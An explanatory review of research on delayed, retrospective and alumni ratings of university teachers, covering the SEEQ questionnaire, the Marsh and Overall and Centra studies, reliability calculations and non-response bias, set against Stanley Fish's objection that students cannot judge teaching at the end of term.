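# Delayed, retrospective and alumni evaluations of teachers

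## What is a delayed rating of a teacher, and why collect one?

In student evaluation of teaching, students score a course and its teacher, usually on a questionnaire in the last weeks of term. A score given at that point is an end-of-term rating, and a delayed rating is one given after the course has ended, whether three weeks or ten years later. Researchers began to collect delayed ratings because many academics doubted that students could judge a course while still taking it. *Student Rating Myths Versus Research Facts from 1924 to 1998* (Aleamoni, 1999) cites a comparison on this point from as early as 1951. The same doubt applies to people who rate an AI system's answer before they have acted on it.

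### The forms and their uses

One of the best-documented forms is the Students' Evaluations of Educational Quality (SEEQ), which the educational psychologist Herbert Marsh developed. *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching* (Marsh, 1984) lists nine groups of items: learning and value, enthusiasm, organisation, group interaction, individual rapport, breadth of coverage, examinations and grading, assignments and readings, and workload. Students answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", according to the catalogue of Learning Lab, a research group at the University of Duisburg-Essen. Some items concern conduct that a student can observe in class, such as whether the explanations were clear, while others concern worth, such as whether the student learned something valuable. A recent study from Oman, *Assessing the students' evaluations of educational quality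 (SEEQ) questionnaire* (2025), describes SEEQ as widely used.

Marsh and Hocevar (1991), in *Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness*, describe how one large private American university collected student ratings. Between 1976 and 1988, its students completed nearly a million SEEQ forms in almost 50,000 classes. Teachers received the forms shortly before the end of term. A student or an administrative staff member ran the rating session from written instructions, and the completed forms went to a central office. The university would not consider anyone for promotion or tenure (a permanent post) without student ratings of some kind.

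Student ratings are almost always used to give teachers feedback. Their other uses vary a good deal, as Marsh's *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching* (2007) shows. Many universities, but not all, require them in promotion cases. At a few, students can buy summaries in the bookshop to help them choose courses, while at many others they have no access to the results. Benton and Cashin, in *Student Ratings of Teaching*, also list teaching awards and programme reviews as uses, and warn that students are not competent to rate some important aspects of teaching.

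The best time to collect a rating depends partly on which of these uses it serves. A teacher who wants to fix a course before it runs again needs the scores within weeks. A committee deciding whether to grant tenure has more reason to ask how valuable the teaching has proved after five years.

### The objection to rating at the end of term

The fourth of Aleamoni's sixteen "myths" is that students cannot judge accurately until they have been away from the course, and possibly from the university, for several years. In 1984, Marsh gave the critics' reason for this belief, which is that students cannot recognise effective teaching until they have had to apply the material in further courses or after graduation. Both men described the objection in order to answer it. The literary scholar Stanley Fish, who agrees with the objection, gives a fuller version.

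Fish (2010), in *Deep in the Heart of Texas*, a column for the New York Times, argued that end-of-term ratings measure present satisfaction, which may have little to do with how deeply students have learned. He compares courses with other services in a longer extract in Patheos' *Stanley Fish on Teaching and Student Evaluations*. A diner can tell the waiter at once whether the food was good, and a dry cleaner's customer can see whether the stain has gone, but after a course "it may be years before I know whether I got my money's worth".

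Fish argues that a course is good because of what it later enables a student to understand, which the student does not yet know at the end of term. Students therefore judge the course by their expectations, and they tend to expect neatness, a clear view of where they are, and answers. Good teaching sometimes withholds all of these on purpose. It may lead a class down paths that end nowhere and make everyone start the inquiry again. Fish also thinks a student may love a course that proves worthless, because the teacher put on a show and never explained the basic concepts, or leave confused by a course that proves valuable decades later. If he is right, end-of-term ratings are not only imprecise but also reward some of the wrong teachers.

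His evidence was mostly letters from readers. After an earlier column about his own demanding high school, as The New Atlantis quotes him, readers wrote that they had hated such a school and were now grateful for it. These letters show that people can change their minds about teaching, but not how often they do, since readers who still hated their school had less reason to write. The premise that students have not yet used anything by the end of term is also weak. By week twelve of a mathematics course, they have needed the material from week three many times and know whether they understood it. They also know whether the teacher kept office hours. The objection is strongest for the items about worth.

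### Ranking and level

Two sets of ratings can agree in ranking, in level, in both or in neither. Suppose three teachers score 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 at the end of term, and three years later the same students give them 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. Each score has risen by half a point, but the order and spacing of the teachers are unchanged. The correlation, which runs from −1 (the pattern of scores is exactly reversed) through 0 (the scores are unrelated) to 1 (the pattern is the same), is therefore 1. If the later scores were instead 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, the mean would still be 3.5, but the correlation would be −1. Marsh and Hocevar call agreement in level "mean stability" and agreement in ranking "covariance stability".

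Fish's objection is mainly about ranking. If hindsight raised every teacher's rating by the same amount, a promotion committee could go on comparing end-of-term scores as before. The objection holds only if the showmen fall in the ranking and the confusing teachers rise, which would make the correlation between end-of-term and delayed ratings low. A general shift in ratings does matter where a university sets a fixed bar, say 3.5 for promotion, because it would move some teachers above or below that bar.

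### Four research designs

The easiest test compares ratings from current students with ratings from graduates, which are called alumni ratings. The graduates need not be the people who gave the end-of-term ratings. Centra (1973), in *The Relationship Between Student and Alumni Ratings of Teachers*, made this comparison for 23 teachers, using people who had graduated five years earlier. This method doesn't require tracing individual students, but the two groups differ in more than the timing of their ratings, because they are different people who were taught in different years.

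Two findings help to size up that problem. Marsh and Hocevar followed 195 teachers through 13 years and 6,024 classes, and found almost no trend: once they allowed for differences between teachers, the year accounted for at most a quarter of one per cent of the variation in any score. So a general drift in teaching is unlikely to spoil the comparison, though some individuals may have improved while others declined. The other finding is a benchmark. When the same teacher gives the same course on two occasions to different students, Marsh reports, the overall ratings of the teacher correlate at .72. A figure of about .7 between students and graduates is therefore roughly what one should expect even if graduation changed nobody's mind. (Only roughly, because a graduate may be rating a teacher across several courses.)

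Asking the same students twice removes the differences between people and between years. The later score is then a retrospective rating. This design produced the best-known figure in the field, Overall and Marsh's correlation of .83 between class averages. It is hard to carry out because universities collect nearly all their ratings anonymously, as Aleamoni points out, so researchers have to arrange in advance to match each student's two forms. They also lose students who drop out or do not reply, and a student who remembers praising a teacher may just repeat the praise.

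Randomly splitting the class avoids that last problem. Half the students get the form in the final week, and the other half get it after the exam or a year later. Both halves had the same teaching, and no one has an earlier answer to repeat. If the two mean ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is either the date or a difference in who responded. However, each student gives only one rating, so researchers cannot see whether individuals changed their minds. If ten students came to like the teacher more and ten came to like the teacher less, the changes would cancel out in the mean.

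Students are easy to survey at graduation because they are still on campus. By then they have had the chance to use their first-year courses in later ones, though few have used anything in a job. The delay ranges from a few weeks for some courses to about three years for others. Marsh describes a 1979 study by Firth in which students rated their classes at graduation and again a year later. Both ratings came after the courses had ended, so comparing them can show whether ratings changed in the first year after university, but not whether they changed between the end of each course and graduation.

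### How many students make a dependable average

Most of these studies correlate the mean ratings of classes because single students' ratings are noisy. Marsh puts the typical correlation between two students' ratings of the same class in the .20s. Reliability is the share of variation in a score that is not random error, and researchers estimate it here from how closely students in the same class agree. For SEEQ, Marsh estimates the reliability of one student's rating at .23.

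Averaging helps because the part of a rating that classmates share stays put while their individual quirks tend to cancel. Take the total variation in single ratings as 1. With a reliability of .23, the shared part is .23 and the individual part is .77. In an average over ten students the shared part is still .23, but the individual part shrinks to a tenth, .077. The reliability of the average is then .23 / (.23 + .077), or .75. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the reliability of one rating, n the number of raters and R the reliability of their average:

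R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Students in the average | Formula, starting from .23 | Marsh's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .60 | .60 |
| 10 | .75 | .74 |
| 25 | .88 | .90 |
| 50 | .94 | .95 |

The two columns nearly match. To match Marsh's values for the larger classes, the formula would have to start from about .27, but he offers them as approximations. The IDEA form, another rating system, gives much the same curve. Benton and Cashin report average reliabilities for it of .78 in classes of 10 to 14 students, .87 in classes of 15 to 34 and .92 in classes of 35 to 49. Starting from .23 and using the middle of each class-size range, the formula comes within about .01 of each reported figure.

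Reliability also limits how strongly two sets of ratings can correlate. When different people supply the two sets, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the sets' reliabilities. Suppose 50 students rated each teacher at the end of term (reliability .94) and only five graduates per teacher answered a later survey (reliability .60). The expected correlation is then at most about .75, even if students and graduates hold identical views on average. A low correlation may therefore mean only that too few graduates replied.

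The ceiling does not apply in the same way when the same students rate twice. The formula counts a student's taste as error because classmates do not share it, but that taste can last for years and affect both ratings. Marsh found a median correlation of .59 between individual students' end-of-term and retrospective ratings, much higher than the agreement between any two classmates.

### Reliability, stability and validity

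Stability is agreement between ratings of the same teaching collected at two times. Validity is how well a rating reflects what it is meant to measure. For example, students in several large statistics classes, each with its own lecturer, might largely agree with their classmates, with the wittiest lecturer rated highest. That agreement would make the class averages reliable. If the same students put the lecturers in the same order three years later, the averages would also be stable. But if the wittiest lecturer's students did worst in the next statistics course, the ratings would have poor validity as a measure of lasting learning, although they might be an excellent measure of how enjoyable the lectures were. Marsh points out that researchers validate an interpretation of a score, not the questionnaire itself, so the same responses can be valid for one purpose and not for another.

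Follow-on performance is how a teacher's students do in later courses that build on the first, as in this example. It is one way to check a rating against something other than another rating.

### Time and outcome information

As time passes after the first rating, students forget details, become less irritated about things like deadlines, and meet other teachers to compare with the first. The delay may also give them outcome information, meaning facts about the results of the course that they didn't have at the first rating, such as a final grade, how easy or hard they found the next course, or the discovery at work that a method was useful.

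A rater can have new information about a course's outcomes without having had much more time to reflect on it, and vice versa. A student who sees the final grade two days after filling in the form has new outcome information but has had little time to mature or reflect. An accountant who took one course in medieval history ten years ago has had plenty of time to reflect on it but may never have used it.

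Marsh describes critics who say that students must apply what they were taught before they can rate the teaching, so testing this objection requires information about outcomes. Much of the research, however, records only how long people waited before giving a rating. The Mathematical Association of America's *student teaching evaluations are effective but not in the way you think* explains why a more direct test is rare. Researchers would have to see how students cope with later challenges that the course should have prepared them for, and an ordinary university cannot run a randomised study that tracks students for years.

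Proposals for later ratings tend not to separate the two. The writer at The New Atlantis would wait at least one semester, because students near the end of term are at their busiest and have neither finished their final work nor received their final evaluations. After the wait, students would be less stressed and would also know their grades, so if the ratings changed, nobody could tell which of the two was the cause. His colleagues object that students would not remember the course after a semester. He replies that if this is true, it would be worth knowing.

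## Do graduates and current students agree about who taught well?

Drucker and Remmers (1951) had alumni and current students rate the same 17 instructors on ten traits. The correlations between the two groups' ratings ranged from .40 to .68, depending on the trait. Instructors whom students rated higher on a trait therefore tended to get higher ratings from alumni too, though there were many exceptions.

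Accounts differ on how long ago these alumni had graduated. Aleamoni says five to ten years. Remmers, in a later survey of the field, wrote of people who had graduated ten years earlier, so ten is the safest single figure. Either way, the alumni had had time to use their education, which is what the critics ask for.

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only seventeen instructors. The lowest, .40, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −.1 to .74, so the two groups may hardly have agreed on that trait. The interval for the highest runs from about .3 to .88. The two intervals overlap too much to show that the groups agreed more on one trait than on the other.

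### Centra's 23 teachers

The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, issued Centra's study as a research bulletin in 1973, and Centra published it in a journal under the same title in 1974. The two publications therefore count as one piece of evidence.

He asked alumni of one college to name the best and worst teachers they had had. Current students rated their teachers on a single item with a five-point scale. Because the two groups answered such different questions, the study has no bearing on whether graduates are more generous or harsher than students. It can only compare rankings, and for this Centra used a rank correlation. One puts the teachers in order on each list, takes the difference d between each teacher's two places, and works out

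ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of teachers and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. For all 23 teachers the result was .75. If there were no ties, this means that the squared differences added up to about 506, or 22 per teacher, so a teacher's two places typically lay between four and five apart. Had the two lists been unrelated, the typical gap would have been more than nine places. A committee could use either list to tell the top third from the bottom third with few mistakes, but not to choose between the ninth teacher and the twelfth.

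A correlation of .75 is also more compatible with Fish's objection than it seems. Suppose that students and alumni rank 21 of the 23 teachers identically, but the students put a showman 4th and a confusing teacher 20th, while the alumni swap the two. That one swap lowers the correlation from 1 to .75, so the overall figure can't rule out a few large reversals.

Some of the disagreement behind the .75 correlation probably comes from the different forms the two groups answered. Two teachers can both average 3 with current students, one because every student gives a 3 and the other because half give a 5 and half give a 1. Alumni asked to name their best and worst teachers will seldom mention the first, while some will name the second as best and others as worst. The first teacher's place on the alumni list then depends on very few answers, which can lower the correlation even if both groups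 hold the same opinions.

Centra reports that alumni ratings correlated somewhat less with current students' ratings for teachers rated only by graduates of their own department. This result is the hardest to interpret. A critic of end-of-term ratings could cite it as evidence against them. A chemistry graduate who works in a laboratory has had far more chances than a history graduate to use what the chemistry teachers taught, and so knows more about the results of their teaching. If using the material changes people's minds about their teachers, agreement with current students should be lowest among these graduates.

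There are more mundane explanations for the drop. A department's own graduates are a small part of all alumni, so fewer people may have rated each teacher, and noisier scores correlate less with any other measure. Many of the current students may also have been taking a single course outside their own subject, which would make them more like graduates of other departments than the department's own. With at most 23 teachers in the comparison, chance could also explain much of the drop. The drop is still a reason to ask graduates how they have used a course, as well as which subject they took their degree in.

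Centra concluded that student ratings are "fairly permanent" and reflect, at least in part, the long-term effects of instruction. His data support the first claim better than the second, because people who named a best teacher may have been thinking of how they later used the course or of how much they had enjoyed the class, and we can't tell which from the nomination alone.

### How much agreement should one expect?

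In 1989, Kenneth Feldman reviewed studies that compared ratings of teachers by different kinds of judges. Kulik (2001) reports in *Student Ratings* that six of these studies compared current students with alumni, and that the average correlation between the two groups' ratings was .69. The six probably include Drucker and Remmers's study and Centra's. If so, the average already includes their results and does not independently confirm them.

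Benton and Cashin cite the same .69 in a passage about students who rated a teacher twice, several years apart. But Kulik describes all six studies as cross-sectional, meaning that one cohort supplied the current ratings and another the alumni ratings. By his description, .69 measures how closely two groups of people agree about teachers rather than how far individuals kept to their opinions.

Kulik calls the correlation of .69 remarkably high, following the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb that about .50 is large. That rule is for research in general and is not much help here, because two groups of students rating the same teacher should agree rather well. A better comparison is the correlation of .72 between two offerings of the same course by the same teacher. Marsh found that this drops to .61 when the teacher gives two different courses. Some graduates will remember a different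 course from the one current students are rating, so one would expect a correlation between .61 and .72 even if graduates' opinions had not changed over the years, and .69 falls within that range.

Aleamoni cites other, less favourable benchmarks, with correlations of .70 to .87 between ratings of the same instructors and courses. Compared with the top of that range, .69 would leave room for a fair amount of real change between the student's view and the graduate's. The benchmark and alumni studies used different forms at different universities, so neither comparison can be exact.

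The reliability of the ratings also limits how high the observed correlation can be. If a typical study had 25 current students and ten graduates for each teacher (numbers chosen only for illustration), the limit would be about .82, and an observed correlation of .69 would correspond to an underlying correlation of about .85. The correction would be smaller with more graduates per teacher.

In *Identifying Exemplary Teachers and Teaching*, Feldman (2007) labels as "untrue" a claim from Aleamoni's list of myths, that students cannot judge accurately until years later. He uses the word because at least one of several research reviews, his own among them, found no evidence for the claim. This is a fair reason to put the burden of proof on the critics, but it does not show that they are wrong. Six comparisons, at least some of them with about 20 teachers, could easily miss a change that affected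 only a few kinds of teacher.

Aleamoni also cites a 1974 report for the University of Illinois as evidence against the claim, listing it among the studies that support the earlier findings on alumni. In that report, he and Yimer compared graduating seniors' ratings with those of current students and colleagues. This is a weaker test than a survey of people who left years ago, because seniors still live among current students and hear the same talk about teachers. The two groups would probably agree even if opinions changed a good deal after people left.

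### Colleagues, observers and the teachers themselves

Alumni agreed with current students more closely than any other group of judges in Feldman's synthesis. The average correlation with current students' ratings was .69 for alumni, .55 for colleagues, .50 for trained outside observers (five studies), .39 for administrators and .29 for teachers' ratings of themselves (19 studies). These averages come from different sets of studies, so the gaps between them are only approximate.

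Howard, Conway and Maxwell (1985) compared evaluations by current students, former students, a colleague and eight trained observers, along with the teachers' self-ratings. Marsh and Roche (1997) report in *Making Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness Effective* that self-ratings correlated .34 with current students' ratings and .31 with former students' ratings, but that the colleagues' and observers' ratings did not correlate significantly with each other, with the current students' ratings or with the self-ratings. Howard and his co-authors concluded that current and former students' ratings had "substantially greater validity coefficients" than those of the other judges.

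The argument for treating this agreement as evidence of validity is that if several measures all reflect good teaching, the better ones should agree with the rest. This works only when the judges make different mistakes. Current and former students both judged the teacher from taking the class, so if a fluent lecturer with little to teach can fool one group, he can probably fool the other, and their shared error will look like validity. Marsh recognizes this difficulty and writes that former students' retrospective ratings are unlikely to convince sceptics. He recommends teachers' self-ratings as a criterion that more people would accept.

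The two self-rating figures also bear on Fish's argument. In his account, the teacher knows why the class is going down a path that ends nowhere, and the students understand only later. If so, former students should have come to share the teacher's view of the teaching, and their ratings should agree with the self-ratings better than current students' ratings do. The correlations of .31 and .34 do not show this. The test is indirect, because teachers have their own reasons for thinking well of themselves, and a small difference in the other direction could be noise. But few other results in this literature allow a specific prediction of the objection to be checked against figures for both groups.

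Students are not necessarily better judges than colleagues. Marsh describes another study by Centra in which three colleagues visited each teacher's classes on two occasions, and the average correlation between colleagues was .26. Two students in the same class agree no better, with a correlation also in the .20s. Student averages are more reliable because they combine more ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such colleagues has a reliability of about .51, compared with about .90 for 25 students.

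Those reliabilities do not fully explain the low correlation between colleagues' and students' ratings, which could have been as high as about .68 but was .20. Either the colleagues were looking for something else in the teaching, or their visits gave them a poor sample of it. Kulik reports a complaint by the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven that a visit alters the teaching, and that much of a teacher's work, such as setting valid tests and grading fairly, does not take place in front of a visitor.

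Observers do better when they watch for longer and record particular kinds of behaviour. In a study Kulik describes, Murray (1983) sorted 54 college teachers into high, medium and low groups by their student ratings from an earlier semester. He then had six to eight student observers each watch three one-hour classes per teacher, a total of 18 to 24 hours. The three groups differed on 26 kinds of behaviour, most sharply in clarity, enthusiasm and rapport. The observers watched a later semester than the one students had rated, so whatever the earlier students had responded to was still visible in the teaching. This makes it less likely that a teacher's alumni and current students are describing quite different teaching, at least over short intervals.

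### What could make the agreement look too low or too high

Comparing different people can distort the result in more than one direction. Some problems make students and graduates appear to disagree more than they do. Kulik considers this cross-sectional design weaker than asking the same students twice because each cohort has different experiences with the teacher. A lecturer may have had a bad year, moved from seminars to large lectures, or rewritten the course after the alumni left. Alumni who remember such a lecturer as dull and current students who find the same person excellent may both be right.

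Scriven (1983) argued that alumni should have no part in personnel decisions, though he allowed them some part in choosing the winners of "Distinguished (Elderly) Teacher Awards". He called alumni surveys "essentially useless for evaluation of teachers" because response rates are usually very low and the replies describe past teaching rather than current performance. Graduates may also be wrong, he thought, about what a new generation will need.

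These are good reasons not to base promotions on alumni ratings, but they are weaker reasons not to use alumni ratings to check student ratings. If most teachers had changed a great deal between cohorts, the two groups' ratings could not have correlated at .69. Changes in teaching can only help explain why the correlation was not higher.

Voluntary participation probably also lowers the correlation between student and alumni ratings. Teachers who agree to let researchers study their ratings are likely to be fairly confident of them, so the weakest may stay out. The remaining teachers are more alike, so small differences of opinion have a larger effect on how they rank. If a college's five worst lecturers had all taken part, students and alumni might well have agreed about them, and the correlation would have been higher.

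Nominations have the opposite effect. A graduate asked to name the best and worst teachers of a whole degree will name those who left a strong impression, and current students probably have strong opinions about the same people. Competent lecturers whom nobody names are left out of the comparison. Centra's .75 therefore describes agreement about memorable teachers, and agreement about a whole faculty could be lower.

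The effect of a low response rate is harder to assess. Graduates who answer a survey may have liked the college more than those who ignore it, but general fondness would not change a ranking much because it would favour all the teachers alike. If people replied out of loyalty to one popular professor, however, their nominations would favour that professor too much and perhaps match current students' views too closely.

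Reputation may be the most serious influence raising the correlation. Students warn one another about some teachers and recommend others, and this advice can keep circulating after the students who first gave it have graduated. Two cohorts that never met may then agree about a teacher partly because they began the course with the same expectations.

Colleagues' ratings suggest how much agreement hearsay can produce. Colleagues who have never visited a teacher's class can agree with students about as well as alumni do. Their ratings correlate with students' ratings at between .48 and .69, according to figures that Benton and Cashin take from an earlier review. Marsh thinks these colleagues probably rely on what they have heard from students. In the study where three colleagues visited each teacher's class, the correlation was only .20, but the university was brand new and reputations had had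 little time to form.

Alumni don't depend on hearsay in the same way, since they attended the classes and had months to find out whether what they had heard was right. Reputation may still explain some of the agreement between cohorts, but Centra's figures and Feldman's average don't show how much.

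## Do the same students change their minds after several years?

Herbert Marsh and J. U. Overall studied this question among undergraduate and graduate business students who finished their degrees at a California State University in the mid-1970s. The students rated the course and the teacher at the end of each class and again one year after graduating. *Long-term stability of students' evaluations* (Marsh and Overall, 1979) first reported the study, and *Students' evaluations of instruction* (Overall and Marsh, 1980) reported it again. Reviewers tend to cite both papers, but the two count as one piece of evidence because they report the same study.

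Ledolter (1999), in *An Introductory Business Statistics Course*, reports that the study covered more than 1,300 students from 100 classes and that 55 per cent of the students completed both surveys. He gives the delay as one to three years, presumably because students took some classes early in the degree and others just before leaving. Marsh writes of "several years", which slightly overstates the delay. Still, by the second survey the students had finished all their later courses and most had probably spent some time at work, so they had had some chance to apply the material.

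### The class averages

Across the 100 classes, the end-of-term averages correlated .83 with the retrospective averages, so the classes ranked in much the same order both times. The median rating was also nearly the same.

With 100 classes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about .76 to .88. That is much narrower than anything the alumni studies can offer with their 17 or 23 teachers. (The true interval is probably a little wider, because the same student's habits can affect the averages of several classes.)

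The figure is also higher than the average of .69 between current students and alumni, so part of the disagreement in the alumni studies probably came from comparing different people in different classes, not from anything graduates learned after they left. It is also higher than the .72 between two offerings of the same course by the same teacher. But as Marsh and Hocevar point out, the students were rating the same offering twice. Their consistency does not mean that the teacher taught equally well the following year.

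If the averages follow a normal curve, a correlation of .83 means that two classes picked at random would keep their order about four times in five, and most of the pairs that swapped would have been close together to begin with. Of the 20 best-rated classes at the end of term, 13 or 14 would still be in the top 20 at the second rating. A committee that gave a teaching prize to the top fifth would therefore choose a fair number of different winners if it waited for the second rating, but it would seldom find that one of the original winners had fallen to the bottom.

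### Single students were less consistent

Marsh and Overall also compared each student's first rating with the same student's second one. The median correlation was .59, which writers quote much less often than .83. The correlation between two students' ratings of the same class was lower still, generally in the .20s, both at the end of term and in retrospect.

The point of the 1979 paper was the gap between .59 and the .20s. Its subtitle presents it as a note on an earlier review, *Consistency and Variability Among College Students in Rating Their Teachers and Courses* (Feldman, 1977). That review had found that individual students agree only modestly with their classmates, although averages over at least 20 to 25 students are quite reliable. Classmates could disagree because they rate carelessly or because they experience the class differently. If carelessness were the only cause, a student's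 two ratings would agree no better than two classmates' ratings do. They agreed far better, which means that much of the disagreement the reliability formula treats as noise must have lasted for years.

Marsh concludes that averaging students' ratings gives a more reliable measure but hides much of the systematic variation among students. Different groups in a class may see the teaching differently and gain different things from it. He noted in 1984 that there had been surprisingly little research on this.

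The lasting part may be a student's generosity as a rater rather than an opinion of the teacher. Some people give high marks to nearly everything, and someone who gave every course a 5 as a student may well do the same as a graduate. Such a person would raise the .59 even if they remembered little about the classes. Subtracting each student's average across all the courses they rated would separate generosity from opinion. The adjusted ratings would show whether a student who had preferred one teacher to another still did.

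### How .59 and .83 fit together

The two correlations are compatible because averaging keeps what classmates share and cancels most of what they don't. To see how much each part must have lasted, set the total variation in single ratings at 1 and divide it into a part common to the class and a personal part. Let

- a be the share common to the class, so that 1 − a is the personal share;
- p be the stability of the common part, meaning the correlation between the class's shared view at the end of term and its shared view years later;
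- r be the correlation between a single student's two ratings;
- n be the number of students in each class average.

The common part contributes a × p to the correlation r. The personal part must supply the rest, r − a × p. Averaging over n students divides the personal part by n. The correlation between the two averages is therefore

[a × p + (r − a × p) / n] / [a + (1 − a) / n]

The numerator is the variation the two averages share, and the denominator is the total variation in an average. With a = .23, r = .59 and 25 students in a class, the denominator is .23 + .77/25, or .261. For the correlation to be .83, the numerator has to be about .216, which requires a p of about .87. The same calculation for other class sizes gives the following values.

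| Students in each average | Stability of the shared view (p) | Stability of the personal part | Correlation of averages if the shared view had not changed at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | .47 | .83 |
| 10 | .95 | .48 | .87 |
| 15 | .90 | .50 | .90 |
| 25 | .87 | .51 | .94 |
| 50 | .85 | .51 | .97 |

This calculation is my illustration, and Marsh and Overall did not report it. It assumes that ratings varied equally at both times, that the same n students supplied both averages, that classmates' personal parts are unrelated, and that .59 is the correlation over all students and classes together. The .23 is Marsh's estimate for a single rater on the SEEQ form. Using .27 instead would lower p by less than .02 in classes of 10 or 25.

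It is unclear how many students contributed to each average. If each of the 1,300 students had rated only one of the 100 classes, there would have been 13 per class. Ledolter does not make clear whether the 1,300 includes people who never answered the second survey. If it does, that figure could be as low as seven. But students in a degree programme take many courses, so most of them probably rated several of these classes, and each average probably includes more students than that.

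Under any of these assumptions, the shared view was very stable, with p between .85 and 1. The personal part was only about half as stable, but it accounts for most of the .59 (about .39 in a class of 25) because it makes up such a large share of a single rating.

The last column helps in assessing Marsh's remark that .83 approaches the reliability of the ratings, which suggests that the correlation was about as high as it could be. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .88 for an average over 25 students, which is close to .83. But the highest possible correlation is about .94 when the same people rate twice, because their lasting personal tastes help the two averages to agree. There was therefore room for a modest but real change in the shared view if about 25 students rated each class, but none if only about seven did.

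### How many students changed their minds?

A correlation is a poor guide to how far anyone's rating moved, so it helps to convert it into points on the scale. If single ratings have a standard deviation of one point on a five-point form, which is a plausible guess, then a correlation of .59 with no change in the overall average means that a student's second rating would differ from the first by about 0.7 points on average. A class average would move by only about a quarter of a point. Many students therefore gave noticeably higher or lower ratings the second time, but most of these changes cancelled out within each class.

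Students can give different answers without having changed their minds. Someone who filled in the same form twice in one week would not match every answer, because people hesitate between a 3 and a 4 or tick in a hurry. To find out how much of the 0.7 points came from the passing of years, researchers would need to measure how far ratings move over a few days and subtract that.

The measured correlation of .83 between class averages is far higher than it would be if the critics were right that students cannot recognise good teaching until they have used it. In that case, students' shared view after graduation should have been rather different from their shared view at the end of term. With a p of .5, for example, which still allows some resemblance between the two, the class averages would have correlated at about .51 in classes of 25 and about .53 in classes of 10. In this programme, at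 least, most teachers' standing with students changed little after graduation.

Even so, the correlation of .83 is compatible with a few large reversals of the kind Fish describes. If the only change between the two surveys was that a few classes one standard deviation above the mean swapped places with as many classes one standard deviation below it, six of the hundred classes could have moved and left the correlation at .83, assuming 25 students per class. With ten students per class, the number is two. Such cases would be a small minority, but the reversal would matter to a teacher considered for tenure on the first set of ratings.

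Marsh mentions in passing that classmates agreed with one another somewhat more in their retrospective ratings than at the end of term. If students had judged mainly by how useful a course turned out to be, one would expect them to agree less, because an auditor and an advertising manager who took the same accounting class have had very different occasions to use it. The students may have forgotten what had pleased or annoyed each of them personally and kept a general impression, but that is only a guess. Marsh does not give the size of the difference, so this is weak evidence.

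### The students who did not reply

In the California study, 45 per cent of the students did not complete both surveys. The researchers also studied only people who finished their degrees, so they had no second rating from students who failed a course and left, or who changed to another subject because of a hopeless teacher.

Response rates can be much lower. In 1997 Ledolter wrote to 439 people who had taken his introductory statistics course at the University of Iowa three years earlier, and only 65 (15 per cent) replied. He sent a second letter to 35 of the others, chosen at random, and six answered. He had expected former students to be eager to help improve the course. He writes that perhaps the letters never arrived, or people forgot to respond, or after three years they did not care.

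Students with low grades were less likely to reply. About 42 per cent of the class had received a C or worse, but only 29 per cent of the respondents had. This matters because students with low grades also answered differently. Ledolter asked people to compare their present opinion of the course with the opinion they remembered having at the time, on a scale where 3 meant "about the same" and 4 "somewhat better". Students with an A averaged 3.55, those with a B 3.45, and those with a C or a D 2.50.

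The average over everyone who answered this question was 3.22, so the course seems to have gained a little in retrospect. The average drops to about 3.06 if the answers are weighted by the grades of the whole class, assuming that the few students who failed felt like those with a D. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from which students replied. Neither average is precise, because the numbers are small and only 46 of the 65 could recall their earlier opinion. Still, although the opinion of the class as a whole stayed almost the same, one group liked the course better than before and another liked it less.

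Ledolter's method relies on memory, which makes it weaker than Marsh and Overall's. A person who now dislikes a course may wrongly remember having disliked it all along, and would then answer "about the same". Marsh and Overall could compare the later rating with the original, but to do this they had to be able to link each student's two forms. Students who know that someone can trace their answers may be more polite both times, or more careful to appear consistent, and either could raise the agreement between the two ratings.

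Selective non-response can easily distort the level of ratings, as in Iowa, but a ranking is harder to overturn. Suppose that all the California students, including the 45 per cent who are missing, began with the same shared view of the classes, and that this view had a stability of .87 among those who replied. Suppose also that the later views of the two groups are related only through that original view. If the stability among the missing students was only .5, the figure for everyone together would be about .83. If their later view was unrelated to their earlier one, it would be about .67. To bring it below .5, the missing students would have had to reverse a good part of their own ranking, and it is hard to see why they would have done so when their classmates did not.

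### From graduation into work

Firth (1979) compared ratings given at graduation with ratings given a year later, a period that covers the move into work. Marsh reports that Firth found good agreement between the two sets of ratings, but does not give a correlation. By graduation, the students had already seen how well their earlier courses had prepared them for later ones, so their new experience over the following year was mostly of life outside the university. If starting work made people reconsider their teachers, the second ratings should have differed from the first.

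In 1981, Marsh and Overall published another analysis, of a programme in which all students had to take the same courses. At most universities, students choose many of their courses and probably already like the subjects of the electives they pick, so it is hard to tell whether a high rating is due to the teacher, the subject or the students who enrolled. Requiring everyone to take the same courses largely removes this problem. The students rated their teachers at the end of each course and again one year after graduation. Both times, the teacher accounted for five to ten times as much of the variation in ratings as the course did.

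Marsh's summary gives no sign that graduates change their ratings of instructors according to how useful the subject has proved. If graduates who found accounting useful at work and organisation theory useless had raised the marks of everyone who taught accounting and lowered the marks of everyone who taught organisation theory, the course would account for more of the variation at the follow-up than at the end of term. However, Marsh gives one range for both occasions, so a drop from ten times to five between them would not show. The students were also asked to rate their instructors, which may have led them to judge the person rather than the usefulness of the subject.

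A course's usefulness is more likely to affect ratings on some items than on others. In a separate study of 1,364 courses, Marsh compared end-of-term ratings of different teachers who taught the same course. Their overall ratings as teachers were unrelated (a correlation of −.05), but the correlation was .23 for items on learning and value, .33 for assignments and .39 for workload. The course therefore has some influence on how much students think they have learned, and a few years of practice might change that judgement. The correlation for these items could be lower than the overall .83.

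The 1981 analysis should not count as a second, independent test of whether opinions last. It has the same authors and follow-up date as the earlier study, and may well draw on some of the same students.

### Other subjects and longer delays

All the students in the Californian study were taking business degrees at one university. This makes the study a fairly demanding test of the claim that students must apply what they have learned before they can judge it, because business graduates are more likely than most to need their coursework within a year. The test is much less demanding for the kind of course Fish has in mind, such as a literature seminar that makes sense to a student only at forty, because the study covered only business degrees and followed students for three years at most.

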